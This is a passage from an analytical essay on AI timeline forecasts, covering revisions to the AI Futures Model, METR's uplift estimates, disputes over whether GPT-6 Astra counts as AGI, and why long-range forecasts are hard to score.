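- Research taste, meaning skill at choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. The stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), whose taste matches that of the best human researcher.
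- Self-improvement without human researchers. The milestones include Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) and then superintelligence, which the team defines by a gap. An AI qualifies if it is ahead of the best humans by twice as much as they are ahead of the median professional, at virtually every cognitive task.

A feedback loop connects the stages. As effective compute rises, AI does more of the coding and chooses better experiments, so the company finds software improvements faster, which raises effective compute further. But improvements get harder to find, and the company's chips limit how many experiments it can run, so faster coding helps less and less. Better taste in choosing experiments can still help, because it gets more out of each one. In the median run, though, taste alone isn't enough for an explosion, because each doubling of the AI's contribution to research would take 20 percent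 longer than the last. The doublings get faster in 38 percent of runs.

With Lifland's settings, the date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 in the old model to December 2031 in the new one. About two years of the delay, the largest part, came from giving AI less influence on research before it fully automates coding. The old model didn't account for software improvements getting harder to find, and it included implausibly large speed-ups from partly automated coding, in part because of the bug. Slower growth in chips and staff, the need for chips to run experiments, and updated estimates of other inputs each added about a year. The later date therefore came mostly from better modelling rather than new evidence about AI.

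The forecasters then used their own judgement to adjust the model's dates. Lifland moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and data shortages. Kokotajlo added a year to his.

It can be hard to see which assumptions matter in a model with so many. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa counts 33 adjustable values in that model. He found that changing just one, which sets how sharply the horizon trend curves upwards, could move the date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. His own model has eight values and doesn't use horizons. He assumes that the share of AI research that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, but never quite reaches 100 percent, and that the share left to humans always limits the pace, as in Amdahl's law. His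 median date for 99 percent automation is in 2032.

Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down. That confidence seems too high for a model he built and wrote up in about 15 hours, with inputs he calls educated guesses. He notes that he probably can't test it on past data, because AI automated very little research before 2025.

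### New anchors for the model

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues added two other ways to estimate when coding becomes fully automated, partly because nobody knew what horizon that would require. They now favour an anchor based on coding uplift. They assume that uplift minus 1, the gain due to AI, doubles at regular intervals. If uplift is $u_0$ today, the gain doubles every $d$ months, and an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of $u^*$, the wait is:

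$$d \times \log_2\left(\frac{u^* - 1}{u_0 - 1}\right)$$

Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2x in August, that the gain doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to 20x. On these estimates, the Automated Coder would arrive after $5 \times \log_2 19$, or about 21, months, in May 2028.

The target is easier to guess than a horizon, but the starting value is very hard to measure. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4x in April, while METR's follow-up trial found between 1.04x and 1.2x, which METR considered too low. Starting from 1.2x instead of 2x makes the forecast date almost a year later. METR's *February 2026 progress report* adds that many developers now run several agents at once, so the time they spend on a single task no longer shows how much AI helps them.

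Self-reports are more useful as evidence about growth, because exaggerating the gain by a constant factor doesn't change its doubling time. In Anthropic's surveys, reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the gain above 1x doubled about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to 3.5 months because the survey about Claude Mythos Preview came after an unusually large jump in capability, and Kokotajlo chose five months partly out of respect for colleagues who expected slower growth. But if people exaggerated more as their enthusiasm for AI grew over those months, even the corrected figure is too short.

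The other new anchor is revenue. The simplest version of the method extends the revenue of the leading AI companies until it is comparable to the output of the world economy. At the end of 2025, these companies earned about \$20 billion a year, and this was growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, it would reach \$100 trillion around the end of 2031. The model instead links the leading company's revenue to its AI's capability, which requires an estimate of the revenue a company would have when it first built an Automated Coder. Nobody has a good way to make this estimate. Lifland and colleagues expect revenue to grow five- to sevenfold a year, so a tenfold error in the estimate would move the date by 14 to 17 months. Revenue can also rise for reasons unrelated to capability, for example if a company moves chips from research to serving customers.

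Kokotajlo was somewhat more confident because all three anchors gave him nearly the same date. Their agreement is fairly weak evidence, because he chose the inputs for all of them. The team tried not to look at the results before choosing inputs, but admits that it may have unconsciously chosen ones that confirmed its views. The three forecasters still disagreed. According to Lifland and colleagues, their medians for the Automated Coder were November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland). Lifland gave it a 10 percent chance of arriving before June 2027 and a 10 percent chance of arriving after October 2070.

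The August version also made the simulated company retrain its models before benefiting from better software. The earlier version left out this delay, which made very fast intelligence explosions too likely, as Ord's work on generation times would suggest.

### Revisions since December 2025

The table gives the two lead forecasters' medians after their own adjustments, except in the last row, where they gave no exact date.

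| When published | Event | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

Much of the change in April came from new data. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that new models had continued the faster horizon trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. But Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a doubling time of four months, that judgement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

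The rows aren't strictly comparable. Until August, the forecasters hadn't agreed whether to allow for deliberate slowdowns, such as government limits on AI. Since then, they have all assumed that AI develops as fast as technically feasible. The change in November is also larger than it looks, because a Superhuman AI Researcher is a later milestone than an Automated Coder.

### Why the model missed the November estimate

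In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4 percent chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up. METR's assessment of Anthropic later implied a speed-up of that size.

A rough calculation suggests why the chance was so low. On Kokotajlo's August estimates, coding uplift would reach about 2.5x by November. Overall progress speeds up by less than this, because research also needs chips for experiments. In Kwa's model, multiplying research labour by $u$ multiplies the pace of software research by $u^{\alpha}$, and the highest value he considers for $\alpha$ is 0.35. Even if AI helped with the rest of the work as much as with coding, the acceleration would be:

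$$2.5^{0.35} \approx 1.4$$

An acceleration of 1.7 would require an uplift of about 4.6x. The AI Futures Model uses a different formula, but it also limits the benefit of faster coding when chips are scarce. Only runs with unusually high uplift, or an unusually large benefit from extra labour, could have reached 1.7 by November.

Lifland and colleagues have looked for the mistake in the model's inputs and structure, but they describe their analysis as highly preliminary and reached no firm conclusion. METR's estimate may also be too high. If Anthropic's total acceleration were only a factor of 1.3, the low end of METR's range, and AI were responsible for 80 percent of it, AI's contribution would be a factor of about 1.24, which the August model could easily have produced.

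The team then forecast the SAR in several new ways. Most of them extend a recent trend without adding any further speed-up from automation.

| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match METR's 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in uplift for each point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
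| Anthropic's data on how far AI automates its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Uplift reported by staff, extended exponentially | Mid-2028 |

The team got the February 2027 date by keeping the old model's assumptions, discarding every simulated future that didn't match METR's estimate, and taking the median of the rest. In the typical remaining run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026, and further automation quickly improved it. When the team also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later because the runs that met both conditions were accelerating less sharply.

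The filtered date is the least reliable of the five. A run that had less than a 4 percent chance in August may have reached 1.7 by combining several extreme assumptions, which also speed up everything afterwards. If METR's estimate is too high, or the model is wrong in a way that no choice of inputs can fix, the filter selects the wrong runs. The simpler methods avoid this problem, but they rely heavily on a few months of data from Anthropic, some of it from staff surveys, so a single error in those data could shift several of the dates in the same direction.

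## Why AI timelines are hard to evaluate

A weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained. After a few hundred forecasts, anyone can check whether it rained on about 30 percent of the days given a 30 percent chance of rain. Kokotajlo and Lifland can't build such a record for the Superhuman AI Researcher they expect in 2027, because it can arrive only once. People may also disagree about whether it has arrived.

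### Deciding whether AGI has arrived

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra caused a disagreement over whether AGI had been achieved. Roytburg (2026) reported in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that Huang, who heads the largest AI chip company, credited the model with achieving AGI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said he personally thought so too. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold, and researchers have no generally accepted test for AGI.

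OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that the company did not formally claim in its launch materials that Astra is AGI. Astra scored 59.3 percent on a benchmark of realistic office tasks and 41.4 percent on one that requires a model to automate a whole workflow. These scores don't show whether Astra meets the charter's definition, which compares AI with people across the economy.

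ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI differently, as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person. Astra looks strong by this standard, since it used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of the benchmark's levels. But ARC Prize doesn't accept the result as proof of AGI, because the benchmark's games are closed and follow fixed rules, unlike the real world.

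Gary Marcus has a third standard, a list of ten difficult tasks. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, has bet Marcus that AI will be able to do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, and a panel of judges will decide. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* reports that Marcus thinks Astra might manage one or two. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the tasks are closer to superintelligence than to AGI, and complains that critics keep changing the criteria. Because their standards differ, these people could agree on what Astra can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

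Forecasting sites try to prevent such disputes with resolution criteria, which are rules for deciding later whether an event has happened. The weaker of the two Metaculus questions began as Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. It requires a single system that can do all of the following:

- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person, of the type used for the silver medal in a chatbot contest called the Loebner Prize
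- score at least 90 percent on a test of working out what ambiguous pronouns refer to
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten such exams in its training data
- explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play

These criteria are much more precise than Huang's claim, but people could still disagree about whether an AI has met them. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* describes an experiment in which people talked for five minutes with GPT-4.5 and with another person, then guessed which was human. They chose GPT-4.5 73 percent of the time. A longer conversation with more suspicious judges might have produced a different result. The stricter Metaculus question, whose criteria appear in Manifold's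 *When will the first general AI system be devised*, requires a two-hour test with judges who are trying to expose the machine.

If people dispute whether a system meets the weaker criteria, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote, so forecasters are partly predicting how those three people would rule. A confident and credible statement from the developer can also be enough to resolve the question.

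The system also has to be publicly known. OpenAI says that an internal model more capable than Astra produced its proposed solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A company could similarly have a system that meets the other criteria while the forecasting question stays open because the public doesn't know about the system.

The current version of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) no longer calls such a system AGI. In mid-2025, its forecasters gave a median of May 2027 and a 25 percent chance of arrival by the end of 2025. By July 2026, the median was August 2028, although AI systems had improved greatly. The forecasters may have become more pessimistic about AI progress, or they may only have doubted that anyone would run the required tests, such as the one from the Loebner contest, which last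 took place in 2019.

### Two questions with answers 69 years apart

Forecasts can be unstable even when the milestone is precisely defined. The gap between tasks and occupations was 56 years in AI Impacts' latest survey but 69 years in the 2023 round, where the 50 percent dates were 2047 for every task and 2116 for every occupation. The first round also had a gap, and *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) put the automation of every occupation 122 years away.

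*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* suggests several explanations. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, respondents considered four jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have made them more cautious. They may also have imagined companies replacing their workers, though both questions included an instruction to consider only whether machines could do the work.

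Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. AI Impacts asked half the respondents how likely machines were to be able to do every task within certain numbers of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. It asked the other half how many years it would take to reach a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance. The first group's 50 percent date was 34 years away and the second group's was 17, though people with settled views would give consistent answers to both questions. AI Impacts doesn't know which is more accurate and gives them equal weight, so its date of 2047 is a compromise between roughly 2057 and 2040.

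Other surveys use different standards. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey that required machines to beat the median paid worker at only 90 percent of economically relevant tasks. A difference between two surveys' headline dates may therefore reflect a difference in the questions rather than in expert opinion.

Survey results may also depend on the choice of experts. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that the largest group in Müller and Bostrom's survey was 72 people from a conference on AGI, a specialised field that most AI researchers don't work in. According to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), the AGI groups in that survey gave the earliest dates. Those dates are not necessarily wrong, but people who expect AGI soon have more reason to work on it. A survey organiser can therefore shift the median considerably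 by choosing whom to invite.

### What five years without AGI would show

Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 10 percent chance of arriving each year, and another gives it 3 percent. Their medians are about 7 and 23 years away, so they disagree strongly. Suppose also that everyone accepts the same definition, and that after five years AGI hasn't arrived. The first forecaster had given this outcome a probability of $0.9^5$, or 59 percent, and the second had given it $0.97^5$, or 86 percent. The evidence favours the second forecaster by:

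$$\frac{0.97^5}{0.9^5} \approx 1.45$$

Someone who had trusted the two equally should now favour the second by only about 1.5 to 1. At this rate, reaching 10 to 1 would take 31 years without AGI.

If AGI arrived in the sixth year, the evidence would still favour the first forecaster by only 2.3 to 1. That forecaster had given the sixth year a 10 percent chance and the other had given it 3 percent, a ratio of 3.3 to 1, but the five years without AGI reduce that ratio.

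To compare forecasters over many events, researchers use scoring rules. The best known is the Brier score. If $p$ is the stated probability, and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, the score is:

$$(p - o)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. The score is a "proper" rule, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. Scoring forecasts by the plain difference between $p$ and $o$ rewards exaggeration, though it seems just as reasonable. The table shows the expected scores of a forecaster who believes an event has a 70 percent chance.

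| Stated probability | Expected Brier score | Expected plain difference |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

If forecasts are scored by the plain difference between the stated probability and the outcome, forecasters do best by claiming to be certain. A proper scoring rule removes this incentive, but it requires probabilities. If a forecaster gives only a median of 2040 for AGI, nobody can tell in 2030 whether the forecast is doing well, because the forecaster never said how likely AGI was by then.

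Bets also show how likely people think an outcome is. Brundage will pay \$20,000 to charity if he loses, while Marcus will pay \$2,000. If Brundage cares only about the money, he should not accept these terms unless he thinks AI has at least a 91 percent chance of doing eight of the tasks in time. He may have just wanted to make a point, but the result in 2028 will at least count for or against a definite claim.

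Intermediate milestones provide evidence much faster. Suppose two forecasters each predict twenty events for the coming year. One gives each event a 60 percent chance, the other gives each 40 percent, and twelve of them happen. The twelve that happened favour the first forecaster by a factor of $1.5^{12}$, and the eight that didn't favour the second by $1.5^{8}$. After one year, the combined evidence favours the first forecaster by $1.5^4$, or about 5 to 1.

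This calculation assumes that the milestones are independent, but one strong new model could reach a dozen of them at once. Together they would then be hardly more informative than a single milestone. The milestones also need to be steps towards the event that people care about. Forecasting next year's benchmark scores correctly isn't much evidence about AGI if benchmarks don't measure the missing abilities.

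### Forecasts that depend on a condition

AI Futures assumes in its current dates that nobody deliberately slows AI down very much. If governments or companies do, and no Superhuman AI Researcher appears in 2027, nobody will be able to score the team's forecast as right or wrong.

AI companies did hold back on training and releases in 2026. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI abandoned its planned rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, and that AI executives have jointly called for a slowdown. Axios reported that OpenAI also paused part of its training for two weeks that summer, and the Associated Press reported another pause in September.

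It isn't clear whether such events break the condition. A two-week pause hardly changes a forecast for the end of 2027, but several longer ones might. Cancelling a public release might not slow progress if the company's own researchers kept using the model. Unless forecasters say in advance what counts as a substantial slowdown, they could use almost any pause to excuse a missed date, and critics could dismiss it as trivial.

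A forecast without the condition avoids this problem. Suppose a forecaster gives a Superhuman AI Researcher a 60 percent chance by the end of 2027 without a slowdown, and 10 percent with one. If the forecaster thinks a slowdown is 40 percent likely, the overall chance is:

$$0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.40$$

The combined number can be scored whatever happens, but it requires the forecaster to predict politics as well as technology. A person deciding whether to support a slowdown needs the two separate numbers, while a person planning a career needs the combined one. Forecasters could publish both with little extra work.

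A forecast can also influence the conditions it depends on. If forecasters warn that AI will soon become dangerous and people slow its development in response, the danger may not arrive on the predicted date. Someone who looked only at the date would conclude that the forecasters had been too alarmed. Conversely, a forecast that AGI is near can attract investment that brings it closer.

### Private evidence and shared sources

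Outsiders can't check much of the evidence behind the latest forecasts, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found informative. Mother Jones also reports that groups like METR get access only at a company's discretion. Anthropic has said it will give six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff, which should help METR learn more but won't necessarily let the public see more.

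METR has also acknowledged that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies. It disclosed that one author of its report received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project, and says that its updated rules would now require someone in that position to withdraw. METR's estimate depends on the team's judgement, which colleagues and friends can influence unintentionally, though none of this shows that the estimate is wrong.

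A simple formula shows how much shared sources weaken agreement as evidence. Suppose ten forecasters each make errors of the same typical size, and the correlation between any two people's errors is $\rho$. Their average is then only as accurate as the average of this many independent forecasters:

$$\frac{10}{1 + 9\rho}$$

If the errors of ten forecasters have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, their forecasts together provide less information than those of two independent forecasters. At a correlation of 0.8, they provide about as much as 1.2 independent forecasters would. Nobody has measured the correlation for AI timelines, but it is probably high among people who changed their forecasts in the same week because of the same report.

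Some forecasters also gain from being believed. Huang declared that AGI had arrived and, in the same post, promised 400,000 more of the chips his company sells. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that, on the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns. AI companies need investors to expect great things from them, and safety organisations attract more support when people think the danger is close. Sceptics also have audiences, who may not reward them for changing their minds. Well-informed forecasters with nothing at stake are therefore hard to find, and considering incentives favours neither early nor late dates.

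### The record of past forecasts

Not everyone who made early predictions about AI was too optimistic, though such predictions have a bad reputation, partly because people remember the confident ones that failed. In 1972, the AI researcher Donald Michie polled people at a lecture series in London. *Forecasting Transformative AI* reports that most expected something like human-level machine intelligence to take 50 years or more, and it had not arrived by 2022.

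The best-known study of AI timeline predictions, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive and found a strong tendency to put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. It also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, which suggested that experts knew nothing useful about the date.

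The second finding was a mistake. In 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts explained that Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column of their own spreadsheet. The column recorded how each prediction was justified, such as by expert authority, but they had read it as recording whether the person was an expert. They acknowledged the error. When AI Impacts sorted the same people by profession, AGI researchers gave earlier dates than the other groups, much as they did in Müller and Bostrom's survey. The corrected data show that experts' and non-experts' predictions differ, but can't show whose are right.

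A forecaster can reasonably keep saying that AGI is "about 20 years" away. Someone who gives AGI a 3 percent chance of arriving each year has a median forecast of about 23 years from now. If AGI hasn't arrived in ten years and the yearly estimate is the same, the median will still be about 23 years away. The date recedes because the forecaster thinks AGI could arrive at any time but has no reason to expect it in one year more than another.

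Between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for machines that can do every task moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. It had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two later surveys, so respondents had good reason to revise their views, but the size of the shift suggests that the 2060 forecast had little basis. Respondents also forecast 32 narrower tasks in both years, and those dates moved only one year earlier on average. For 11 of the tasks, they moved later. If experts had based the general date on their forecasts for specific abilities, the two kinds of forecast would probably have moved more closely together.

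Experts have also often predicted specific AI abilities too late. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI experts gave it 8.6 percent and superforecasters 2.3 percent, and it happened in July 2025. The experts did better, having given the outcome almost four times the probability, but their Brier score was 0.84, far worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50 percent.

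The 2023 survey was further off on mathematics. Respondents gave AI a 50 percent chance of being able to prove theorems publishable in top journals within 22 years, and expected it to be able to wire a new house sooner. They gave it the same chance of solving long-standing open problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years. Three years later, AI systems had produced hundreds of research results. OpenAI had claimed a solution to one Millennium Prize problem, and Mother Jones reports that an Anthropic mathematician claimed to have used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, another of the prize problems. Both claims need independent checking, but even without them the survey's dates for mathematics look decades too late.

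*AI 2027* erred in the opposite direction. A self-assessment in early 2026 found that progress in 2025 on the quantities it had forecast was about 65 percent as fast as predicted. The scenario had AI agents scoring 85 percent on SWE-bench by mid-2025, but the best score that summer was about 75 percent. At that pace, a milestone predicted for the end of 2027, 33 months after the scenario's publication, would take 51 months and arrive in mid-2029. Most of the qualitative predictions for 2025 were on schedule.

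The forecasters deserve credit for publishing predictions specific enough to grade, and then grading them. But they were judging their own work, and qualitative predictions are easy to grade generously. Naam, a harsher judge, estimates that the scenario overstated the length of real research tasks that AI can do alone by a factor of more than 100, though he praises the forecasters for warning that such a gap was possible. If the length of tasks AI can do doubles every four months, even a hundredfold error makes a forecast only about 27 months too early. Naam thinks the growth is slower, which would make the delay longer.

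Experts have mostly underestimated what AI can do on tests, while the most prominent forecast of a rapid intelligence explosion overestimated what it can do in practice. People can therefore cite this record to defend either an early or a late date for AGI.

### From short-range to long-range accuracy

A good record over one or two years is evidence that a forecaster understands the present trend, but weaker evidence about whether the trend will continue. For example, steady four-month doublings of AI's time horizon and the superexponential version described earlier differ by only about five weeks after three doublings, which is too little to detect with current measurements. By month 40, the horizon has grown about a thousandfold under steady doubling but is infinite under the superexponential version.

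Early dates for superintelligence depend mainly on AI speeding up AI research, a feedback loop that had barely begun in 2025. The 65 percent grade therefore tested *AI 2027* mostly on the years before its distinctive claims apply. Likewise, an expert who wrongly expected slow progress on benchmarks might still be right that chips or human judgement will limit automated research. Poor short-range forecasts are a reason to trust someone less, but they don't show which long-range conclusion is correct.

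The record of past forecasts supports giving wider ranges. A survey's median can move 13 years in one year, or 69 years when the question is worded differently, so a forecaster who is confident of a date to within two or three years needs much better evidence than past forecasters had.

Even so, as Lifland told titotal, people can't avoid relying on some timeline, and a rough one is often enough. Suppose a government could spend \$1 million on preparations that would prevent a loss of \$20 million if AI took over AI research before 2030. The preparations are worth the money if the chance of that is above 5 percent, so a forecaster who says 10 percent and one who says 60 percent should both recommend them. Their disagreement matters more for choices that depend on a particular date, such as whether to start a five-year research project.

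Mowshowitz draws a similar conclusion from his own forecast. He considers a plan bad if it needs more time than there might be, or if it assumes that the crucial events will happen in 2027 and has no fallback. A probability distribution shows how likely AI is to arrive at a time a plan doesn't cover. If a safety project will finish in 2030 and its director gives dangerous AI a 30 percent chance of arriving earlier, she can see that she also needs a plan that would work sooner.
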